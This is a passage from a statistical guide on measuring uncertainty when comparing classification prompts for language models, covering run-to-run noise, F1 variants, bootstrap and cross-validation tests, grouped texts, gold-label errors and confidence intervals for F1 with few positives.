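The item-level method assumes that the random draws for different texts are independent. This assumption fails if one request labels a batch of 20 texts, since one early token can then affect all 20 labels. The influence values should then be summed within each request, as for several texts by one writer. The assumption also fails if a change such as a model update affects a whole run. Run totals that vary much more than expected from the variation in individual answers are a sign of such a problem.

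Item noise also needs a correction, because an item's average over K runs still contains run noise. The variance between these averages exceeds the item variance by the run variance divided by K. In Wang's test with five runs, omitting this correction when comparing two models gave errors of about 70% in the item variance, even with 2,000 questions.

### Running a prompt against itself

Before comparing two prompts, a developer should compare two runs of the same prompt. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and likens it to checking a laboratory scale by weighing the same object twice. The test compares two independent samples from the same model. Because their true difference is zero, the measured difference shows how large a difference noise alone can produce.

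Two runs of prompt A would agree on 475 of the 500 texts (95%). Three runs would all agree on about 92.5%, which is well within the range that Gupta and colleagues measured for real models. Even with this much agreement, the difference in F1 between two runs would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points (3.7 × √2). In roughly one pair of runs out of three, the F1 scores would differ by at least 4.9 points, the difference between prompts A and B. Prompt B found 33 positives, and prompt A would find 33 or more in 13% of its runs.

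The check takes one extra run and can also reveal technical faults. If two runs at temperature 0.7 agree on every text, the service may have stored the first run's answers and returned them again. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial services partly because of such undisclosed storage. Wang found that some Llama results varied less than expected and suspected faulty settings.

The runs should alternate (A, B, A, B) so that a change in the service affects both prompts equally. The two runs of A must also be separate, because reusing the same answers on both sides of the comparison makes the noise look too small.

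A lead much larger than the difference between two runs of A probably does not come from a lucky run. It could still come from a lucky set of texts, because the null test uses the same 500 texts for both runs, so item noise cancels completely. The check can therefore cast doubt on a gain but cannot establish that it is real.

### Three F1 scores from the same runs

Once there are several runs, there are at least three ways to turn them into one F1 score, and they estimate different things.

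The mean F1 across runs estimates the expected F1 of one run on this test set. The pooled F1, calculated once from the total true positives, false positives and false negatives of all runs, estimates the score that a single run would approach on a very large set of similar texts.

For prompt A, the mean F1 across runs and the F1 from pooled counts differ by less than 0.001. They can differ a great deal when the test set has very few positives. Suppose a test set has five positives, one run finds all five, another finds none, and neither produces a false positive. The mean F1 is 0.5, but the pooled counts are 5 true positives and 5 misses, which give an F1 of 0.67.

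The F1 of a majority vote is computed from each text's most common label across runs. It measures a different classifier from a single run, one that sends several requests for every text. Voting makes the model's more likely label even more likely, whether or not that label is correct. If a single run finds a positive case with probability 0.6, a vote of five runs finds it with probability 0.68. If the probability is 0.4, the vote lowers it to 0.32.

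In the running example, the model flags each uncertain text with probability one half. A majority vote of five runs does the same, so it changes neither the average F1 nor the run noise. Averaging the F1 scores of five runs reduces the run noise from 3.7 points to 1.7. If the model instead flagged the 20 uncertain positives with probability 0.6 and the 30 uncertain negatives with probability 0.4, one run would score about 0.68 and a majority vote of five about 0.72. Voting alone would then raise F1 by almost as much as prompt B's lead.

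The choice of target can decide which prompt or model looks better. In one of Wang's examples, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of being right on each question and the other with a 61% chance. Averaging over enough answers per question makes the 1-point difference clear. Taking a majority vote over many answers removes the difference, because both models then get every question right. With only one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the comparison can't reliably detect a 1-point difference.

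Voting does not always help. Palacios and colleagues ran their two-model pipeline three times, and the runs scored between 0.902 and 0.906. A majority vote over the three runs scored 0.899, because the pipeline wrongly removed the same ambiguous phrases in every run.

The reported score should match how the prompt will be used. Someone who will send one request per text should report the mean or pooled F1, and someone who will use a vote of three should test a vote of three. Gupta and colleagues give majority-vote F1 as their main result, which applies to a system that sends three requests per report. F1 from a single request per report may be slightly higher or lower. Reporting only the best of several runs matches no later use, because nobody can count on getting that run again.

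### More runs and lower temperatures

Averaging over more runs reduces run noise but not item noise. With K runs, the variance of the score is the item variance plus 1/K of the run variance. Miller gives the example of a test where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The item variance is then 1/12 and the run variance 1/6, so run noise makes up two-thirds of the total variance with a single run. The table shows how much variance remains in that example and the standard error of prompt A's F1.

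| Runs | Variance left in Miller's example | Standard error of prompt A's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.8 points |
| 2 | 67% | 5.2 points |
| 4 | 50% | 4.8 points |
| 6 | 44% | 4.7 points |
| Unlimited | 33% | 4.5 points |

The second run helps most, and after the fourth there is little left to gain. For prompt A the gain is small from the start because run noise makes up only about two-fifths of the variance. Extra runs are worth more when comparing two prompts, since much of the item noise cancels. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models must differ by about 8 percentage points to reach significance when each answers every problem once. Averaging over many answers brings this down to between 2 and 4 points. (The number of runs worth paying for also depends on the cost of labelling more texts, which a later section covers.)

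Five runs of prompt A on the same 500 texts give 2,500 answers, but these answers are not independent. Putting their pooled counts into the delta method as if they were gives a standard error of 2.6 points, when the correct figure is 4.8. Miller warns against this mistake. Significance tests that use several runs must also account for the repeated texts.

When the model answers with a single token and the service reveals the token probabilities, repeated runs are unnecessary. Miller recommends scoring each item by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which removes sampling noise. For F1, the developer can sum the probability of "yes" over the positive items to get the expected number of true positives, and over the negative items to get the expected number of false positives. This method does not work for models that reason at length before they answer.

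Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove run noise, even though it takes less compute than repeating runs. In the example above, the probabilities of a correct answer range evenly from 0 to 1, and temperature 0 turns each of them into either right or wrong. This removes the run variance but raises the item variance from 1/12 to 1/4, which is the total variance of a single run at temperature 1. Averaging several runs would reduce that total at temperature 1 but not at temperature 0, because averaging reduces run noise and not item noise. Wang's result on CRUXEval, where the total variance was the same at both temperatures, is consistent with this explanation.

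A lower temperature can also change the score itself. If the probabilities of a correct answer range evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, the expected accuracy is 0.67 at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the same model correctly answers every question whose probability is above one half. These are three-quarters of the questions, so accuracy rises to 0.75. Two prompts may therefore rank differently at temperature 0 than at temperature 1.

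Miller makes an exception for anyone who wants to study the model at the new temperature, and that exception covers many classification projects. If the final system will label texts at temperature 0, the developer should test the prompts at temperature 0, because the score at temperature 1 would describe a system that nobody will use. The item noise at temperature 0 is then real uncertainty about that system. At temperature 0, most of prompt A's 50 borderline texts would get the same label every time, so the F1 score would be almost the same in every run. That would not make the score precise, because it would still depend on which labels those texts happened to get, and a slightly reworded prompt could change many of them.

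## Variation between test sets and data splits

Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same text would score differently on another 500 texts. How much that matters depends on whether the developer wants to compare the prompts on these 500 texts or on similar texts in general.

### These texts or texts like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the report behind NIST's announcement, calls these two targets benchmark accuracy (on a fixed set of questions) and generalized accuracy (on all the questions that could have been included). The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, suits generalized accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy, because the choice of questions adds no noise when the set is fixed.

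The distinction carries over to F1. With prompt A's run noise of 3.7 points and item noise of 4.5 points, the standard errors are:

| Target for prompt A | Standard error with 1 run | Standard error with 4 runs |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on these 500 texts | 3.7 points | 1.9 points |
| F1 on texts like them | 5.8 points | 4.8 points |

Suppose the developer ran each prompt twenty times and B's average lead stayed at 4.9 points. If B's scores vary as much between runs as A's, the standard error of that lead from run noise would be only 1.2 points. B would then almost certainly be better on these 500 texts, but it might still be worse on another 500.

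The same choice arises for anything a study samples. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) had three language models rate the appropriateness of second-language learners' replies under four prompts. A reliability coefficient, where 1 means no measurement error, was 0.93 when the three models represented capable models in general and 0.98 when the conclusion covered only those three. The ratings were identical in both calculations, so the increase came entirely from the narrower claim.

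Two tasks with the same average score can also differ in whether more runs or more questions would help most. In a NIST example, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, they varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question. More runs would therefore help most on the logic problems, and more questions on the table problems. NIST separated the two kinds of variation with a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates a difficulty for every question. Keller and colleagues found that mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to plain averages, with narrower intervals, but required extra assumptions.

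### Redrawing the test items

The direct way to measure item noise would be to label many new sets of 500 texts and see how much F1 varies between them. The bootstrap imitates this with the one test set that exists. For prompt A, it works as follows:

1. List the 500 texts, each with its gold label and the model's answer.
2. Draw 500 entries from the list at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some texts will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
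3. Compute F1 on the drawn entries.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the standard deviation of the resulting scores as the standard error. The range that holds the middle 95% of them is a simple confidence interval.

The method works because a random sample resembles its population, so scores vary between redraws about as much as they would between fresh test sets. For prompt A, the standard deviation comes out close to the delta method's 0.058, and the interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.74. One redraw might contain 33 true positives, 12 false alarms and 19 misses, which gives an F1 of 0.680. About a fifth of prompt A's redraws score at least that high, so prompt A's own results often reproduce prompt B's score. (With few positives, such intervals can contain the true value less often than they should, as the next section explains.)

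Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes and scores. F1 is such a score, and with the bootstrap the developer doesn't have to derive a formula for its standard error.

Fraile-Hernández and Peñas (2025), in *On Measuring Large Language Models Performance with Inferential Statistics*, applied this procedure to a small language model that looked for political narratives in 800 Spanish tweets. They ran one prompt 30 times and drew 5,000 bootstrap samples. To combine several runs, they pooled all the answers and drew 800 from the pool. The resulting interval describes a single run on a new test set, however many runs go into the pool. To get an interval for the average of several runs, the developer must draw whole texts and keep all the answers to each text together.

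Fraile-Hernández and Peñas also used significance tests to compare the bootstrap scores of different runs, and about 96% of the comparisons between single runs came out significant, even though all of those runs used the same prompt, model and tweets. The tests treated each of the thousands of bootstrap scores as a new observation, but all the scores were recalculated from the same tweets. With 5,000 redraws and a standard deviation of 0.058, two runs of prompt A would differ significantly in a t-test if their average scores were 0.0023 apart. With more redraws, an even smaller difference would be significant. The spread of the bootstrap scores is already the standard error, so dividing it by the square root of the number of redraws understates the uncertainty.

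A bootstrap interval covers only the sources of variation that the developer resamples. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, trained a news classifier and a modified version of it three times each and bootstrapped the three differences in accuracy. The modification raised accuracy by 1.03 points, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.20. That interval covers variation between training runs on one fixed set of 7,600 headlines but not variation between headlines, so a different set of headlines could give a gain outside it.

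#### Redrawing positives and negatives separately

In an ordinary bootstrap, the number of positive cases varies from redraw to redraw. With 50 positives among 500 texts, it falls between about 37 and 63 in 95% of redraws. A stratified bootstrap draws 50 texts from the positives and 450 from the negatives, so the count stays at 50.

The choice between the ordinary and stratified bootstrap should depend on how the developer built the test set. If 500 diary entries were sampled at random and 50 were positive, the number of positives would vary from one such sample to another, and the ordinary bootstrap is correct. If the developer kept searching until there were 50 positives, a new test set built the same way would also contain 50, and the stratified bootstrap fits better. For prompt A the choice hardly matters, since fixing the number of positives lowers the standard error only from 0.058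 to 0.056.

Stratifying also prevents redraws that contain no positives. These practically never happen with 50 positives, but with only three, about 5% of ordinary redraws would contain none. Stratified redraws would still reuse the same three positive texts, so they provide no information about how the model would handle a fourth.

### When data splits matter

Machine-learning studies often build a classifier on one part of the labelled data and test it on another, then repeat this with different splits. Whether prompts also need repeated splits depends on whether anything in the prompt condition comes from the labelled data.

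Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, separates questions about classifiers from questions about learning algorithms. A company that sells an instrument for sorting blood cells wants the best classifier, because every customer gets the same one. It needs to account for which cells are in the test set. A company whose email program builds a new junk filter from each customer's own messages wants the best learning algorithm. It needs to account for which messages each filter learns from, as well as which are in the test set.

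The developer wrote the fixed prompt without fitting anything to the 500 texts, so splitting them into folds (equal parts) adds no information. A developer could split the same 500 answers in half at random 100 times, compute prompt B's F1 lead on one half each time, and run a t-test on the 100 leads. The p-value would tend to shrink as the number of splits grew, even though the developer had labelled no new text.

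Re-splitting measures real variation in three common cases:

- The prompt contains worked examples (few-shot examples) that the developer draws from the labelled texts. Other examples might have given better or worse answers.
- The model returns a score, such as a confidence from 0 to 100, and the developer uses labelled texts to choose the threshold above which a text counts as positive.
- The developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on labelled texts.

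Whether the developer should vary the worked examples depends on how the final system will use them. If it will always contain the same eight, it is a fixed classifier, and only item noise and run noise matter. If each hospital will insert eight examples from its own records, the developer is testing a procedure for making prompts and should vary the examples. The simplest way is to keep a separate pool of labelled texts, draw perhaps ten sets of eight examples from it, and run each resulting prompt on all 500 test items. If there are too few labelled texts for a separate pool, the developer has to re-split the data.

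### Tests for repeated splits

Cross-validation divides the labelled texts into k folds. Each fold serves once as the test set, while the developer builds the classifier from the other folds. This gives k differences between two methods. An ordinary paired t-test on these differences assumes that they are independent.

The ten score differences between two methods in ten-fold cross-validation aren't independent, because any two training sets share eight of the ten folds. If the shared texts happen to favour one method, they favour it in nearly every fold. The differences then shift together, and the spread between them does not show the size of that shift. The t-test divides by that spread, so its p-value is too small. Dietterich found that this test produced somewhat too many false positives. A t-test on many random splits, where the test sets overlap too, produced so many that he advised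 against ever using it.

His alternative is the 5×2 cross-validation test:

1. Split the labelled texts at random into two halves.
2. Build both classifiers on one half and test them on the other, then swap the halves. This gives two differences, d₁ and d₂.
3. Estimate their variance as s² = (d₁ − d₂)²/2.
4. Repeat with four more random splits.
5. Divide the very first difference by the square root of the average of the five variances, and compare the result with a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. At the 0.05 level, it must be above 2.57 or below −2.57.

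The two training sets within a split share no texts, which removes the most serious overlap between training sets. The numerator of the test statistic uses a single difference because Dietterich found that the average over folds was sometimes badly off. For methods that take too much computation to run ten times, Dietterich recommends McNemar's test, which counts the texts that only one of the two classifiers gets wrong.

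The result of the 5×2 test depends on which of the ten differences comes first, even though the order should not matter. *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning* (Alpaydin, 1999) proposes combining several of the possible statistics into one. In simulations, the combined version gave fewer false positives and detected more real differences. The 5×2 test also trains and tests on halves of the data. In the running example, each half would contain about 25 positives, and the standard error of one F1 score would be about 0.08.

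Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, kept the t-test and corrected its standard error. Suppose a developer makes J random splits and gets J differences, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/J). The observed variance between the differences, s², estimates only σ²(1−ρ), because luck that all the splits share does not spread them apart. Dividing one expression by the other gives the factor by which to multiply s²:

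1/J + ρ/(1−ρ)

Nobody can measure ρ directly from one dataset. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by the share of texts in the test part, which turns the formula into:

SE = √( (1/J + n_test/n_train) × s² )

An ordinary t-test uses only 1/J. Adding n_test/n_train raises the factor from 0.20 to 0.45 with five folds, so the standard error is 1.5 times as large. With ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, the factor rises from 0.01 to 0.121, and the standard error is 3.5 times as large. Because n_test/n_train does not shrink as J grows, further splits of the same texts can't make the result arbitrarily precise. In their simulations, Nadeau and Bengio gained little power from more than 15 splits.

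The approximation assumes that a classifier's result on a text does not depend on which training texts were used. This is plausible for worked examples in a prompt, where changing the examples may not change most answers, and the correlation between splits comes mainly from texts shared by their test sets. It is less plausible for fine-tuning, where the true correlation may be higher and the corrected test may still find significant differences too often.

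Nadeau and Bengio checked the tests by drawing 500 samples of 300 letter images from a collection of 20,000. They compared two classifiers that they had adjusted to perform equally well. Each test was supposed to report a difference in 10% of the trials. The uncorrected test on random splits reported one much more often, while the corrected test stayed close to 10%. The 5×2 test also kept its false-positive rate low but often missed real differences.

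scikit-learn's *Statistical comparison of models using grid search* shows how much the correction can matter. It compares two classifiers on 100 simulated data points with ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives. The better classifier leads by 0.010. Without the correction the t-value is about 2.6, which is significant, and with it the t-value is about 0.75, which is not.

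### Averaging F1 over folds

Accuracy comes out the same whether the developer averages it over equal folds or computes it once for all texts. F1 does not. Suppose prompt A's 500 answers fall into five folds with ten positives each:

| Fold | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0.47 |
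| All texts | 30 | 15 | 20 | 0.632 |

The F1 scores of the five folds average 0.626, and the pooled F1, which uses the total counts, is 0.632. Averaging precision and recall over the folds and then computing F1 from those averages gives 0.628.

This table gives no evidence that prompt A is unstable, even though its scores range from 0.47 to 0.80. With ten positives, F1 has a standard error of about 0.13, and the standard deviation of the five scores is also 0.13. Dividing that standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 0.059 for the mean, almost the same as the delta method's 0.058. The close match is partly luck, since a standard deviation from five numbers is a rough estimate. When nothing is fitted to the data, item-level methods estimate the standard error better.

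Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, informally surveyed dozens of articles and found all three ways of combining folds in use, with the method usually unstated. The choice can change F1 considerably. In one of their examples, a text classifier was tested on 1,504 documents, only 15 of them positive, split into four folds. The pooled F1 was 0.58, the average of the fold scores was 0.69, and F1 computed from average precision and recall was 0.73. Two of the folds contained most of the false positives, and averaging reduced their effect.

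To find out which version is right on average, Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times with classifiers whose true F1 they knew. Only the pooled F1 was almost free of bias. The average of the fold scores came out too low, because bad luck lowers F1 more than good luck raises it. In the running example, a typical fold has 6 true positives, 3 false alarms and 4 misses, and scores 0.632. Finding one more positive raises that by 0.068, while finding one fewer lowers it by 0.076. The bias grows as positives become rarer. With five positives per fold and a true F1 of 0.80, it was below 1% of the score, so in the running example, with ten positives per fold, it is small compared with the standard error.

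A fold in which the model gives no positive answers causes much larger errors. Suppose this had happened in fold 5. That fold's precision would be undefined, and software either scores its F1 as 0 or skips it. Scoring it as 0 gives an average of 0.53 over the five folds. Skipping it gives 0.66, which is higher than prompt A's original score even though the model now finds four fewer positives. The pooled F1 is 0.59. The gap between the two averages is more than twice prompt B's lead.

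Forman and Scholz note that scoring such folds as 0 tends to favour classifiers with more false alarms, because a cautious classifier is more likely to give no positive answers in a fold. They recommend pooling the counts and stratifying the folds so that each has the same number of positives. If a developer instead split the running example into ten folds at random, there would be about a 4% chance that at least one fold had no positives.

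### Texts that come in groups

Texts by one writer, or passages from one document, are not independent draws. If the model misreads a writer's style, it may misread all of that writer's texts, and five texts then carry little more information than one.

The design effect measures the loss. It is the variance of a score when the calculation takes the groups into account, divided by the variance it would have if all items were independent. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. Miller measured the standard error both ways for Anthropic models on three benchmarks with grouped questions. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in several languages. Squaring the ratio of the standard errors gives the design effect:

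| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but a much smaller effective sample size. This is because DROP has more questions per passage (about 16, compared with 3), and its results for questions on the same passage are more alike.

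For F1, only groups among the positive cases and false alarms matter, because a true negative has an influence value of 0. In an extreme case, the 50 positives might come from ten writers with five texts each, and prompt A might find every text by six of them and none by the other four. The counts would still be 30 true positives and 20 misses, so F1 would still be 0.632. Summing the influence values for each writer before squaring gives a standard error of 0.119, about twice the 0.058 for independent texts. The design effect is 4.2, so the 50 positives are equivalent to about 12 independent ones. Detecting this grouping in a spreadsheet of 500 labelled texts requires a column for the writer.

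To guard against this problem, the developer should bootstrap by resampling whole writers, keeping all their texts together. In cross-validation, all texts by one writer should go into the same fold, because a worked example by a writer who also appears in the test fold can reveal the answer. Forman and Scholz consider such leaks, for instance through near-duplicate texts, a more common problem than the way people average F1.

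### Wrong gold labels

All resampling methods copy the gold labels along with the texts. If coders mislabeled a text, the label stays wrong in every redraw and every fold, and the confidence interval does not widen to account for the error.

Labeling errors have a large effect when positives are rare. If coders mistakenly mark 1% of the 450 negative texts as positive, four or five of the roughly 50 gold positives, about 9%, are false. Overlooking as few as three positives among 500 texts can also change which prompt scores higher. Suppose three of prompt A's 15 false alarms are really positives. Correcting their labels raises A's F1 from 0.632 to 0.673. If prompt B flagged the same three texts, its F1 rises to 0.720 and it stays ahead by about as much as before. If B did not flag them, it has three more misses and its F1 is 0.660, which is lower than A's.

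Palacios and colleagues found errors of this kind in their gold standard for patient identifiers. The models had removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, such as abbreviations of the hospital's name, and the scoring counted them as false alarms. An expert reviewed 49 of them and confirmed that all were identifiers. A prompt that named the hospital's own kinds of identifiers and warned against removing too much scored 0.893, lower than the basic prompt's 0.918, partly because some of its correct removals were counted as false alarms.

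The errors also clustered, with the 49 cases involving only 22 different terms. Marking those terms wherever they occurred in ten notes added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. One gap in the annotators' instructions can therefore produce dozens of wrong labels that all favour the same prompt.

Rechecking labels can introduce its own bias. Palacios and colleagues point out that the candidates for correction came from the models' own output, so the models partly get credit for what they found. When comparing two prompts, the developer should recheck the texts where either prompt's answer differs from the gold label, and the coders should not know which prompt gave which answer. The developer should also recheck a random sample of the texts where both prompts match the gold label, since a model and a coder can make the same mistake.

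*RDMA* (Wu, Sun and Cross, 2025), a study of finding rare diseases in hospital notes, shows how large corrections to annotations can be. Earlier annotators had listed 192 different rare diseases in 117 documents, and 120 remained after a human review. Some errors came from abbreviations such as "NPH", which can mean normal pressure hydrocephalus, a brain condition, but in notes about insulin means a type of insulin. A reviewer working with a language model that flagged doubtful cases counted 135, partly because the model found diseases that the human reviewer had overlooked.

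Using a language model as the coder adds another error that more texts can't remove. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that part of the variance in benchmark scores comes from a judge model's tendency to favour particular systems. Adding different judges reduces this variance, but adding items doesn't. If the gold labels come from one model, a prompt that reproduces that model's errors will score too high, however many texts the test set has.

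### Test sets unlike the texts in use

Resampling a test set estimates only how much scores would vary across samples from the same source. In the study by Wu and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model given no worked examples reached an F1 of 0.70 for rare diseases on a collection of published texts and 0.23 on real hospital notes. Recall was almost the same (0.57 and 0.60), but precision fell from 0.90 to 0.14. The hospital notes are long and full of abbreviations, which gives the model many more chances to produce false positives. A bootstrap interval around 0.70 would not have predicted the F1 on the notes.

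One system's lead over another can also change between test sets. On 100 cancer notes, the best language model in the study by Palacios and colleagues had an F1 of 0.920, and an older program for removing identifiers had 0.779. On 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, the scores were 0.894 and 0.866, which reduced the lead from 14 points to 3. The neurology notes contained mostly standard identifiers such as names and dates, which the older program handles better than local abbreviations. A developer who plans to use prompt B on next year's texts, or on texts from another clinic, should label some of those texts and test both prompts on them.

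## Confidence intervals for an F1 score with few positives

The simplest 95% confidence interval for prompt A's F1 is 0.632 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.518 to 0.745. The 95% is a target for coverage, the share of repeated samples whose intervals contain the true value. With few positives, several common methods have coverage well below 0.95.

The methods differ little for prompt A, so a smaller test set is a useful second example. Suppose the set has 80 texts, eight of them positive, and the model finds five of the positives, misses three and wrongly labels four negatives as positive. The F1 score is then 10/17, or 0.588.

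### The delta method and the bootstrap

The delta method gives an interval of 0.31 to 0.87 for the small set. Delta intervals are always symmetric around the observed score, so they can extend below 0 or above 1 when the score is near either limit. In one simulation by Lam and colleagues, with 25 texts and a true F1 of 0.8, 23% of the delta intervals extended outside the 0 to 1 range. For a perfect score, the delta interval has zero width.

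The bootstrap method from the previous section, called the percentile bootstrap, gives an interval of 0.22 to 0.83 for the small set. Its intervals always stay between 0 and 1, but it too fails when the observed F1 is 1. Every resample of an error-free sample is also error-free, so the interval has zero width.

The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa) uses the same redraws but reads off different percentiles:

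1. Find the share of redraws that score below the observed F1. If it is not one half, the redraws are off-centre, and both percentiles shift to compensate.
2. Leave out each text in turn and recompute F1. If a few texts raise the score a lot while many lower it a little, or the reverse, the effects are skewed. The skewness gives the "acceleration", which shifts the percentiles again.
3. Read the interval at the adjusted percentiles instead of at 2.5 and 97.5.

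For prompt A, the acceleration is 0.003, and the BCa interval matches the percentile interval to two decimals. For the small set, the acceleration is 0.020, which alone moves the percentiles to about 3.0 and 97.9. BCa also can't give a useful interval for a perfect score, because every redraw has the same F1.

*Decoupling Parcellation from Classification* (2026), a study of detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, used BCa on a test set of 81 people, 21 of them patients. Its F1 intervals were 0.10 to 0.49 wide, with a median width of 0.23. One reason it gives for choosing BCa, that closed-form variance formulas are unreliable in small samples, is sound. Its other reason, that F1 has no such formula, is wrong because the delta method supplies one.

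### F1 as a proportion

Anglin also uses the bootstrap for F1, arguing that F1 is not a binomial proportion and that no formula for its interval is readily available. The first point is correct, but F1 can be calculated from a proportion in one step.

That proportion is the Jaccard coefficient (J), which Hand and colleagues call F*. It is the number of true positives divided by the number of texts that are positive or that the model labels positive, and F1 equals 2J/(1+J).

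If the texts are a random sample, the number of true positives is binomial given the number of relevant texts, because each relevant text has the same probability of being a true positive. Any confidence interval for a binomial proportion therefore works for J. F1 rises whenever J rises, so converting both ends of the interval to F1 gives an interval with the same coverage.

The Wilson interval is a good choice for J. The textbook interval takes its standard error from the observed share. Wilson's method asks instead which true shares would put the observed share within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from each candidate share. With k true positives among m relevant texts and z = 1.96, the answer is:

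(k + z²/2) / (m + z²) ± z/(m + z²) × √( k(m−k)/m + z²/4 )

For prompt A, k is 30 and m is 65. The formula gives 0.464 ± 0.118, so the interval for J is 0.346 to 0.581. Converting its endpoints to F1 gives 0.514 to 0.735. In the small set, k is 5 and m is 12, so the interval is 0.193 to 0.680 for J and 0.32 to 0.81 for F1.

Lam and colleagues proposed this method three years before Anglin's paper. They called it "Wilson indirect" and compared it with three other formulas. Clopper-Pearson is another interval for J, designed so that its coverage never falls below 0.95. "Wald" is the delta method. "Wilson direct" applies Wilson's idea to the standard error of F1 itself, which requires solving a fourth-degree equation. Lam and colleagues simulated a million test sets for each condition. The table gives the coverage when half the texts are positive and precision and recall are both 0.8.

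| Texts | Clopper-Pearson | Delta method | Wilson direct | Wilson through J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.976 | 0.905 | 0.949 | 0.952 |
| 50 | 0.968 | 0.925 | 0.949 | 0.952 |
| 100 | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| 500 | 0.957 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.950 |

Lam and colleagues simulated only populations with at least 50% positives, but their results still apply to rare classes because true negatives don't affect J. The results depend on the number of relevant texts, which averages 60% of the texts in this condition. A hundred texts therefore contain about 60 relevant ones, close to prompt A's 65. The small set has only 12, which puts it near the top row.

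The two Wilson versions have almost the same coverage and differ slightly in width. At 25 texts, the version that goes through J gives the shorter interval when the true F1 is 0.8 (0.328 against 0.368), and the direct version gives the shorter one when the true F1 is 0.32. With more data, the intervals from all four formulas converge. Lam and colleagues also tested a language model that looked for suggestions in 833 forum posts, 87 of which contained one. Its F1 was 0.740, and the four intervals differed by at most 0.010 at either end.

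Anglin recommends the Agresti-Coull interval for recall and precision, which adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the textbook formula. Applied to J for prompt A, it gives 0.514 to 0.735, the same as the Wilson interval. Calculating the interval through J does not work for macro F1, which averages several F1 scores and is not a function of one proportion. The binomial argument also assumes that the number of positives varies by chance. If the developer fixed it at 50, the interval is slightly too wide, because the standard error is 0.056 rather than 0.058.

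### Added counts and uniform priors

Anglin's own proposal is a small change to the percentile bootstrap:

1. Add one imaginary text to each of the four groups, so that prompt A has 31 true positives, 16 false positives, 21 false negatives and 436 true negatives.
2. Draw 504 texts with replacement from this enlarged set and compute F1.
3. Repeat 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores.

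Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that uses the same four enlarged counts. The unknowns are the probabilities that a text falls into each of the four groups. A probability distribution describes what is known about them, called the prior before the data and the posterior after. The prior treats every combination of the four probabilities as equally likely, which is written Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1). The posterior for prompt A is then Dirichlet(31, 16, 21, 436). The analyst draws 2,000 sets of probabilities from the posterior, computes F1 for each, and takes the middle 95% of the F1 values as a credible interval. Anyone who accepts the prior can say that the true F1 lies inside this interval with 95% probability.

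The simulation is unnecessary for F1 because, under this posterior, J follows a beta distribution with parameters TP + 1 and FP + FN + 2, and many spreadsheets can compute its percentiles. With parameters 31 and 37, the interval for J is 0.340 to 0.574, so the interval for F1 is 0.51 to 0.73.

Both methods in effect add three relevant texts to the data, one labelled correctly and two wrongly. Those three texts alone would have an F1 of 0.5, so both methods pull the estimate towards 0.5. For prompt A, the added texts make up 4% of the relevant texts and lower F1 from 0.632 to 0.626. For the small set, they make up 20% and lower F1 from 0.588 to 0.571. If a model finds all five positives in a set of 50 texts without a false alarm, they make up 38% and lower F1 from 1 to 0.857.

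| Method | Prompt A (50 positives, F1 0.632) | Small set (8 positives, F1 0.588) | Perfect score (5 positives, F1 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.52 to 0.75 | 0.31 to 0.87 | 1 to 1 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.22 to 0.83 | 1 to 1 |
| Bootstrap with added counts | 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.27 to 0.80 | 0.57 to 1 |
| Dirichlet posterior | 0.51 to 0.73 | 0.30 to 0.79 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
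| Wilson through J | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.32 to 0.81 | 0.72 to 1 |

Lowering a perfect score on five positives is reasonable, because the score is probably partly luck. But the adjusted score is too low when the prompt really is excellent, and too high for some poor prompts. A model with one true positive, one false alarm and six misses has an F1 of 0.22, and adding one count to each group raises it to 0.31. Adding more than one count per group makes matters worse. When Anglin added two successes and two failures to samples of fewer than 50 with a true proportion of 0.9 or 0.95, coverage sometimes fell as low as 0.25.

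### Coverage in simulations

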